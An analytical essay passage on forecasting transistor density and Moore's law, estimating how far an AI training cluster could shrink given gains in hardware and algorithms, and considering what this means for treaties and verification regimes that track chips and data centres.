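For a forecast τ years ahead based on m past yearly changes, the expected squared error contains the factor (τ + τ²/m). The first term comes from new shocks and the second from error in the estimated growth rate. For a forecast 20 years ahead based on five yearly changes, the terms are 20 and 80, so error in the growth rate accounts for most of the expected squared error. With 40 yearly changes, the second term falls to 10.

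This method, applied to the Intel densities up to 2000, forecasts 136 MTr/mm² for 2025, which is 29% below the outcome. It does much better than the straight line because it starts from the Pentium III. With data up to 2010, it forecasts 243 MTr/mm², which is 28% too high. The 95% range for the forecast made in 2000 runs from about 1.6 to 12,000 MTr/mm². This range is too wide to be of much use for planning, but it is a fairer reflection of the uncertainty in forecasting 25 years ahead from 29 years of irregular growth.

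Even this formula assumes that the underlying growth rate never changes. Suppose density doubles every two years until the day of the forecast and every three years afterward. A forecast based on the old rate then overestimates growth by a sixth of a doubling each year and is 18 times too high after 25 years. More data from before the change would make the estimate of the old rate more precise but would not reduce this error. Farmer and Lafond note that if μ varies over time, squared errors can grow faster than τ².

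They nevertheless defend extrapolation, based on a test of 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. For each of 53 technologies, they chose a past date, forecast later costs from only the five preceding yearly changes, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. Technologies that improved faster also had larger yearly shocks, so extrapolations of computer hardware need caution.

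The test is biased in favour of trends. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the full record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that forecasts from time trends and from Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units produced, usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that either forecast is right.

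### Announcements that scaling would end

By around 2000, forecasts of the end of Moore's law were common enough to be a joke in the industry. The engineering problems behind them were often real. Leakage, for example, stopped clock speeds from rising in the following years, but manufacturers still raised density several hundred-fold.

In the mid-2000s, Gordon Moore expected transistors to reach a fundamental limit within 10 to 20 years. Between 2012 and 2016, he and several other forecasters predicted that Moore's law would end around 2025. Density was still rising in 2025, when TSMC began producing its 2 nm process with a claimed 20% gain in logic density. The forecasts look much more accurate if they are read as predicting only that density would no longer double every two years by then.

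The most accurate of the earlier warnings was in the 2010 update of the semiconductor industry's international roadmap, which forecast that density would double only every three years from the end of 2013, a 16-fold increase by 2025. Density rose 19-fold from Apple's A7 in 2013 to the Snapdragon of 2025. Doubling every two years would have produced a 64-fold increase.

The roadmap was wrong about the timing, though. It implied that transistor density would increase fourfold by 2019, but the density of Apple's phone chips increased almost ninefold. The forecast looked far too pessimistic in 2019, and it became more accurate only because density grew slowly in the years that followed.

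Company executives have also disagreed about the pace. Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said in 2015 that doubling took about two and a half years. Pat Gelsinger, who held the post in 2023, said it took closer to three. In 2022 remarks quoted in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said growth had slowed from tenfold to twofold every five years. The twofold rate is close to the density growth of TSMC's logic processes between 2020 and 2025. But the tenfold rate implies doubling every 18 months, which is faster than density has grown over any long period since the early 1970s, so Huang was probably describing computing performance, which also benefited from faster clocks.

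### Veedrac's case for the long trend

In the 2021 essay "Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress", the forum writer Veedrac argued in detail for extrapolating the trend in transistor density. Veedrac plotted the density of leading chips over 50 years, found that it had doubled every 2.5 years with little deviation, and rejected the common view that growth had already slowed. Veedrac concluded that past false alarms should make people sceptical of new ones, but conceded that the trend would end one day, possibly suddenly.

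Veedrac's doubling period is right, but the essay's figure for the total increase in density, more than 30 million-fold, is too high. Doubling every 2.5 years for 50 years gives only about a million-fold increase, and density rose roughly 700,000-fold from Intel's 4004 to the M1. Thirty million is closer to the growth in the number of transistors per chip.

Veedrac's review, published four years later, gives the M1's density as "227 transistors/mm²". This must be 2^27 with the superscript lost, since 2^27 is 134.2 million and the M1 has 16 billion transistors on 119 mm², or 134.5 million per square millimetre. A density of 227 million would be much higher than the M1's manufacturing process allows.

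The review concedes that progress since the M1 has been poor. The densest chips had improved by only about 35%, and Veedrac regretted not having seen how serious the stall in SRAM would be. The review also says that density was no further below the long trend than it had often been before. Both statements are consistent with the projections above, because the M1 was far above the trend. From the M1 to the 2025 Snapdragon, density rose 41% in five years, a rate that doubles density every ten years. The essay therefore forecast the level of density in 2025 well, but forecast its growth after 2021 badly.

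A more specific forecast is likely to fail. Veedrac read the industry roadmap of the time as allowing about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, 20 times the density of the Nvidia GPUs then on sale. Rubin has about 210 million per square millimetre, only about three times the density of the A100. If TSMC's A14 process arrives in 2028 with the promised gain, its logic will have a nominal density of roughly 310 million per square millimetre.

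The figure of one billion may come from treating the smallest footprint of a transistor as the area it takes up in a real circuit. The roadmap's planned gate and metal pitches for 2028 would allow 1.5 billion transistors per square millimetre. Logic on TSMC's 7 nm process reaches about a fifth of the density that the footprint allows, and a fifth of 1.5 billion is again about 300 million.

Veedrac also expected a new kind of memory to displace DRAM, probably by 2030. According to the review, there has been little recent news about most of the candidates, and novel devices of this kind rarely succeed. Veedrac's prediction that developers would spend enough to build much larger machines, whether or not transistors kept shrinking, has held up far better.

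Veedrac expected AI performance to grow in proportion to density and clock frequency, unless designers made major changes to their chips. They did, and the review found that performance had risen too fast to test the claim. Nvidia's figures allow a partial test. Since the H100, 16-bit operations per square millimetre have grown at about the same rate as density, as Veedrac predicted. Headline performance has grown faster because packages have become larger and number formats shorter.

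### Cannell's objection and his odds

Jacob Cannell, the most persistent critic in the comments on the essay, argued that energy already limited GPUs more than the number of transistors did. He said that without a matching gain in efficiency, higher density would only add dark silicon, the part of a chip that has to stay idle. He also complained that Veedrac had hedged too much to be proved wrong. Cannell himself gave a 65% chance that ordinary AI processors would perform about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a 100-fold gain.

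Veedrac was more pessimistic about efficiency. Even if density stayed on trend for six years, it would rise only a little over fivefold, and energy per operation improves more slowly than density. Veedrac also replied that GPUs run at such high power that the last watts add little speed. Designers could therefore use extra transistors by running each one at lower power.

Neither argument accounted for how much more power buyers would accept. Power per GPU in the record machines more than tripled between 2019 and 2025. Cannell was right that energy would be a central constraint, but buyers could relax it by paying for more electricity and better cooling.

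Cannell's odds can't be checked until 2028, and the result may depend on the number format. At 16 bits, the B200 of 2024 performed about three times as many operations per joule as the A100 of 2020. Veedrac's review gives a similar estimate of 2.9-fold, which came from an AI model, and extends it to about eightfold by 2028. That would fall just short of Cannell's tenfold gain. A 100-fold gain would require another 33-fold improvement in the four years after the B200.

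If shorter number formats count, the tenfold gain has already happened. The B200 is 4.4 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, so its 4-bit efficiency is about 13 times the A100's at 16 bits. Cannell could claim this as a success with some justification, because in a later comment he expected only a twofold gain from better transistors and about a fivefold gain from hardware for low-precision matrix arithmetic. But a gain from shorter numbers is weak evidence of progress in miniaturisation, and developers can't use 4-bit arithmetic for every part of training.

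### The forecast of slower progress in 2023

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, predicted that density would keep rising at a "sub-Moore" pace. The forecast relied mostly on what chipmakers had told their investors and customers. TSMC had announced density gains of 30% for its N3E process and more than 10% for N2, after gains of 74–88% for earlier processes. The paper also quotes leading executives who said that progress had slowed, although they had a strong incentive to sound optimistic. It acknowledges that the quotations are selective but argues that they reflect a broad consensus.

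Evidence so far supports the main forecast. The first 3 nm iPhone chip, released a few months after the paper, was 36% denser than the first 5 nm one. The paper's 30% figure came partly from an inflated density for the older process, so the close agreement makes the method look more accurate than it was.

The paper is less reliable about when the slowdown began. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders date it to about the 14 nm node, which fits Intel's chips. But Apple's phone chips doubled in density every 1.9 years between 2013 and 2019, as Apple moved from 28 nm to 7 nm.

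Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the transistor density and clock speed of AI processors to grow more slowly than they had from the A100 to the H100. They saw the most room for improvement in the number of operations per transistor per clock cycle, but thought its growth would probably slow too.

Density has grown faster than forecast. It rose about 22% a year from the A100 to the H100 and about 21% a year from the H100 to Rubin, partly because Nvidia used more of the density that each process allowed. Operations per transistor did worse, falling slightly at 16 bits since the H100. This figure already includes any change in clock speed.

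Despite slower growth in density, the paper forecast that operations per dollar would improve 10- to 100-fold over about 15 years. Someone could therefore accept its view of transistors and still expect AI hardware to become much cheaper.

### Long trends and known technical steps

The best argument for extrapolation is that engineers know the obstacles ahead in detail but can't list solutions that nobody has invented yet. A forecast based only on known steps therefore tends to show progress ending when current ideas run out, and that point keeps moving later as people invent new solutions. The long trend already includes many solutions that earlier forecasters did not foresee. Farmer and Lafond add that experts may copy one another or have a commercial interest in the answer. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

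Forecasters who work from technical steps can answer that a trend continues only while its causes do. Clock speeds rose for decades, then stalled when voltages could no longer fall. Growth in DRAM and SRAM density also slowed sharply. In each case, the slowdown was hard to predict from earlier growth, but someone who understood the device could see the constraint. Manufacturers also need many years to bring a new idea into production, so an invention still unknown today is unlikely to affect chips sold three years from now.

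Which method is stronger depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Within the period that chipmakers have already planned, their announcements are the better guide, though they are often optimistic. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* claims that plans may slip but are "never unexpectedly beaten". Apple's progress up to 2019 shows that this claim is too strong for the industry as a whole, but it is a reasonable starting point for a single manufacturer's next process.

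Technical forecasts lose most of this advantage beyond the planned period. The industry white paper that forecast an end to shrinking around 2024 did so only seven years ahead, and Epoch AI's 2022 model used process names as if they were physical dimensions. The long-term trend is then a useful starting point if the forecaster allows for a wide range of growth rates rather than simply extending the latest one.

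The two approaches now give forecasts that differ enough to test. If density doubles every 2.5 years, it will triple between 2025 and 2029. TSMC's announced processes imply that logic density will rise by about 28% over the same period. Stacked transistors could bring density closer to the old trend in the 2030s, but TSMC has not announced them for any process due by 2029.

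## Calculating how much smaller a training machine could become

A large training cluster of 2024 fills roughly 500 racks. After ten years of hardware progress, an equally fast machine might need between one and about 70. Energy efficiency and power per rack account for most of that range, and transistor density for little of it. Better algorithms could shrink the machine much further if it only has to train an equally capable model. But the largest machines will keep growing unless developers stop raising their spending.

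### A cluster of 16,000 H100s

Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 4 × 10^25 operations and that the cluster needed 27 MW of power capacity, or 1,700 W per GPU. The GPU dies cover 13 m² in total. The GPUs have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, so the run used about 41% of peak on average.

Epoch AI gives no rack count, so the calculations below assume four eight-GPU servers per rack, which makes 500 racks. Each rack draws about 34 kW, including Epoch AI's allowance for the power used by the other parts of a server.

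If density is the only thing that improves, the silicon shrinks as follows:

| Doubling period of density | Shrinkage in 10 years | Silicon after 10 years | Shrinkage in 20 years | Silicon after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 32 times | 0.41 m² | about 1,000 times | 0.013 m² |
| 3 years | 10 times | 1.3 m² | about 100 times | 0.13 m² |
| 5 years | 4 times | 3.3 m² | 16 times | 0.81 m² |

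The H100 dates from 2022, so the ten years end in 2032. If transistor density doubles every three years, counting from 2024, when Meta finished the model, would make the machine's forecast size for any given year 1.6 times too large.

Nvidia's density has doubled about every three years since 2017, while TSMC's logic density has doubled about every five years since 2020. The five-year row is the safer choice for the next decade, though it may still be optimistic because TSMC's plans up to 2029 imply slower growth. Four of the ten years have passed, and at the estimated speed of Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 processor, the same peak rate would take about 6.3 m² of silicon, roughly half the original area.

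### Adding energy and rack power

Three other factors affect the result. The low and high values below come from trends and plans described in earlier sections.

| Factor | Low gain in 10 years | High gain in 10 years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 4 | 32 | Doubling every 5 or 2 years |
| Operations per transistor | 1 | 2.4 | No growth, or 9% a year |
| Operations per joule | 7 | 29 | Growth of 22% or 40% a year |
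| Power per rack | 1 | 18 | 34 kW as now, or the 600 kW planned for Nvidia's Kyber rack |

Multiplying the first two factors gives the reduction in silicon area, between 4-fold and 76-fold. Operations per joule determine the site's power, which falls from 27 MW to between 0.9 and 3.7 MW. The last two factors determine the number of racks, unless fitting the silicon takes more racks than the power limit requires.

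A Kyber rack should hold 576 dies, or about 0.46 m² of silicon if each die covers 800 mm². Taking that as the most silicon a rack can hold, and leaving operations per transistor unchanged, the cluster would need this many racks after ten years:

| Gain in operations per joule | Power per rack | Racks if density rises 4-fold | Racks if density rises 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 34 kW | 68 | 68 |
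| 29 | 34 kW | 17 | 17 |
| 7 | 600 kW | 7 | 4 |
| 29 | 600 kW | 7 | 1 |

With ordinary racks, a training machine would need the same number of racks whether density rose 4-fold or 32-fold, because power alone determines that number. Density matters only once engineers can supply several hundred kilowatts to each rack and cool it.

Energy also limits how far the silicon can shrink. If density rises 32-fold and operations per joule only 7-fold, each square millimetre of GPU gives off about 3.8 W, more than four times as much as an H100. Unless cooling improved that much, designers would have to slow the chip down or spread the work over more silicon. If heat output per square millimetre stayed at the H100's level, the area could shrink only 7-fold, however dense the transistors became.

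The gain in operations per joule could be smaller than the low value for energy. If smaller transistors were the only source of savings and voltage stayed fixed, a 4-fold rise in density would only double operations per joule, and the cluster would still fill 250 racks of 34 kW.

Switching to 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI expects developers to do by 2030, would roughly halve all these figures once, even on existing H100s.

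Memory has little effect on how small the machine can get until it is already very small. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 6.5 TB for a model with 405 billion parameters, plus room for intermediate results. The original GPUs had far more than that, but holding 6.5 TB would take 23 Rubin packages. In the fastest 20-year case in the first table, the processor silicon shrinks to the area of 16 H100 dies. By then, memory could keep the machine from shrinking further, especially if DRAM density only doubles each decade.

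### How fast algorithms reduce the computation

A forecast that holds the model's capability fixed divides the hardware requirement again, this time by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is the factor by which researchers have cut the computation needed to train a model to that capability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain by first putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. They then related each model's capability C to its training computation F:

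C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability improves with extra computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so k is the slope of capability against computation within a family. It averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

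The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family alone implies a 4-fold gain per year, Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain, and the full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they estimated a 9-fold gain, with a range of 3 to 40.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, got higher figures by tracking the model that reached each capability level with the least computation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 60-fold for 2023–2025, and forecasts 20-fold for the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates 10-fold a year and cites published ranges from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

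Lower estimates usually measure something narrower. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed and finds a gain of 1.6-fold a year. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates to get about 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5, but it is mainly about the cost of running models, so its figure is only indirect evidence about training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6.

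Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of different quantities that all imply halving times of six to eight months. One concerns training computation, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the prices of running open models.

### The same model on a smaller machine

The table combines these rates with a doubling of density every three years. It assumes that the run still takes 72 days and that operations per transistor don't change.

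| Algorithmic gain per year | H100-sized dies needed after five years | Years until one die is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 42 |
| 1.6-fold | 480 | 14 |
| 2.5-fold | 52 | 8 |
| 6-fold | 1 | 5 |
| 10-fold | 1 | 4 |
| 20-fold | 1 | 3 |

The rate of algorithmic progress affects the result far more than the rate of density growth. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, lengthening the doubling period of density from two years to five only raises the figure in the last column from 7.7 years to 9.2.

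I would not extend the higher rates for a decade. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, ten years of progress would reduce Meta's 72-day run on 16,000 GPUs to about ten seconds on one of them. Nobody has shown that so little computation could produce such a model, and this can't be tested with the method used for the estimates.

There are three more reasons to doubt that past gains would carry over to very small machines.

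Some methods save more computation at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared LSTMs, an older type of language model, with the transformers that replaced them. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. According to the paper, total algorithmic progress over ten years could be only 20-fold for models trained with 10^16 operations, compared with an earlier study's estimate of 22,000-fold. A forecast that holds capability fixed involves smaller training runs each year, so each new method of this kind would save less than the last. The evidence is limited, though, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23.

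Much of the gain may also come from better data, including text written by larger models. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's performance and took about 3% of the computation. But developers had to train the original first, so the small machine depended on a larger one.

The model has to fit into memory too. At 16 bytes per parameter, a package with 288 GB of memory can train a model with about 18 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B has. One chip would be enough only if researchers found a much smaller model that was equally capable.

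Progress could also speed up if AI systems took over more of the research. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulation runs, this produced a self-sustaining acceleration without more computing hardware, though he warns against treating that share as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty in his model is the rate of efficiency gains, which also has the largest effect on the results in the table above.

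### Counting a gain twice

Published trends overlap, so multiplying them together can make a future machine look much too small.

Using prices is the easiest way to count hardware progress twice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year because of cheaper hardware, economic forces and better algorithms. After allowing for hardware and competition, the paper estimates algorithmic gains at about 3-fold a year. A forecaster who used a 7-fold price decline as the algorithmic rate would predict a machine 69 times too small after five years, and also multiplying by hardware progress would count that progress twice. The paper's prices are also for running models rather than training them.

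Growth in operations per square millimetre already includes growth in transistor density. If operations per square millimetre grow 1.35-fold a year and density accounts for a factor of 1.25, multiplying the two rates overstates the shrinkage more than ninefold over a decade. Using performance per chip would overstate it further.

Gains in operations per joule and in operations per square millimetre shouldn't be multiplied together. The first reduces the machine's power and the second reduces its silicon area, so a machine that needs a tenth of each is not a hundredth of the size.

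A training run that lasts three times as long needs only a third of the machine for the same amount of computation, even with no improvement in the hardware. Epoch AI projects that training in 2030 will need 24 times less power for a given amount of computation than Meta's run did. That figure is the product of three factors: 4 from more efficient hardware, 2 from 8-bit numbers and 3 from longer runs.

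### The largest machines and the effect of spending

For the largest machines, the annual growth factor of silicon area is that of performance divided by that of operations per square millimetre. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If operations per square millimetre grow 1.35-fold a year, silicon area grows 2.5 / 1.35 = 1.85-fold. At the slower rate since the H100, about 1.2-fold, silicon area would more than double each year.

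The largest site in May 2026 had the computing capacity of about 760,000 H100s, which would take about 540 m² of silicon at the B200's speed per square millimetre. If capacity grew 1.85-fold a year, the area would reach 6,300 m² by 2030, nearly the size of a football pitch. To keep the area constant, speed per square millimetre would have to double every nine months.

Power requirements support the same conclusion. Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B. Even with the 24-fold saving, they would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's training run, or 6 GW. Epoch AI considered campuses of 2–5 GW feasible by then and expected that a developer could get 2–45 GW by spreading a run across many sites.

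These projections assume that developers keep spending more. If the budget for the largest machine and the price per square millimetre of installed silicon both stayed constant instead, the machine would keep the same silicon area and become 1.35 times as fast each year. Its power draw would still rise about 5% a year if operations per joule grew 1.28-fold a year, the long-run rate Epoch AI uses.

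If newer silicon costs more per square millimetre, a constant budget buys less of it and the machine shrinks slowly. If falling demand forces chip designers to accept lower profits, the same budget buys more silicon and the machine grows for a while. With operations per square millimetre growing 1.35-fold a year, the largest machine would shrink as fast as that growth allows only if developers stopped making it faster and bought 26% less silicon each year.

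Spending hasn't levelled off yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even so, Epoch AI predicts in posts reproduced in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* that no site will be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that growth in site size will then return to its trend. A forecaster who looked only at that pause could mistake it for the end of growth.

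If spending slows, the machine needed to train a model to a fixed capability might also shrink more slowly. A University of Chicago team found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, published by Epoch AI, that the most important past algorithms took large amounts of computation to develop and test. With smaller budgets, researchers might find fewer such methods. Chipmakers would also have less revenue to pay for denser processes.

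### Claims about shrinking hardware in AI policy

Writers on AI policy care about the size of training machines because governments may want to find or restrict them. Few published claims that these machines will become smaller or easier to hide depend on transistor density.

In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI researcher Peter Barnett considers a treaty that would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. He warns that such a treaty would probably become unworkable if algorithms improved until a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments could respond by lowering the limits and monitoring smaller clusters, but each step would be more intrusive, and he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

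This forecast holds capability fixed, and Barnett supports it with estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3- to 60-fold a year. Based on these estimates, the required computation is probably falling fast. They don't establish when one GPU would be enough, because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a dangerous model today, and the gains may be smaller for small training runs. Transistor density would change the date only slightly.

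Barnett's other concerns don't depend on machines getting smaller. Smuggling and ordinary sales could spread chips too widely to track, and developers could link many small clusters into one large training run. He also points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on a few, so a government may need to monitor small machines even if training never moves to them.

Assessing whether a training site could be hidden requires a forecast that holds compute constant, and energy efficiency is the most important factor in that assessment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors should track chips instead of data centres, partly because better efficiency and distributed training will make small groups of chips harder to detect by their power use. It cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10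 MW, and chips could be hidden in any of them.

The efficiency trend supports this argument, and the calculation needs no assumption about transistor density. At 1,700 W per GPU, a 10 MW site can run about 5,900 H100s. If operations per joule grow 1.28-fold a year, a site with the same power could do the work of about 69,000 H100s after ten years.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers hidden sites with the capacity of 100 to 100,000 H100s. It concludes that the largest would be difficult to hide but that inspectors could never fully rule one out. A site of that size would need 170 MW with actual H100s but about 14 MW after ten years of the same efficiency gains, so a 2026 judgement about how easily inspectors could find it may not hold in the 2030s.

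The paper also estimates the maximum size of a hidden cluster by counting chips. Researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the company that owns them and could probably trace many of the rest, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. This estimate doesn't depend on the building's size or power use.

Other proposals rely on training sites staying large. War on the Rocks describes data centres and their power sources as visible physical infrastructure. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports on Epoch AI's public map of such sites. Epoch AI used construction progress and Elon Musk's posts to estimate that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors were running at Colossus 2. Growth in the largest machines supports the assumption that record-breaking sites will stay visible, but governments might not be able to see a smaller site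 training last year's best model.

Proposals that track the chip supply are less exposed to this problem. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few companies. That would remain true if training machines shrank, as long as they still needed advanced chips and production stayed concentrated. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, especially rules for AI developed in data centres. Its finding about data centres would help little if dangerous training moved elsewhere.

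Writers who start from transistor density usually don't use it to predict a small training machine. Asterisk uses it to forecast how much computation developers will be able to afford, and *The pace of progress, 4 years later* argues that physics places practically no limit on how large AI systems can become.
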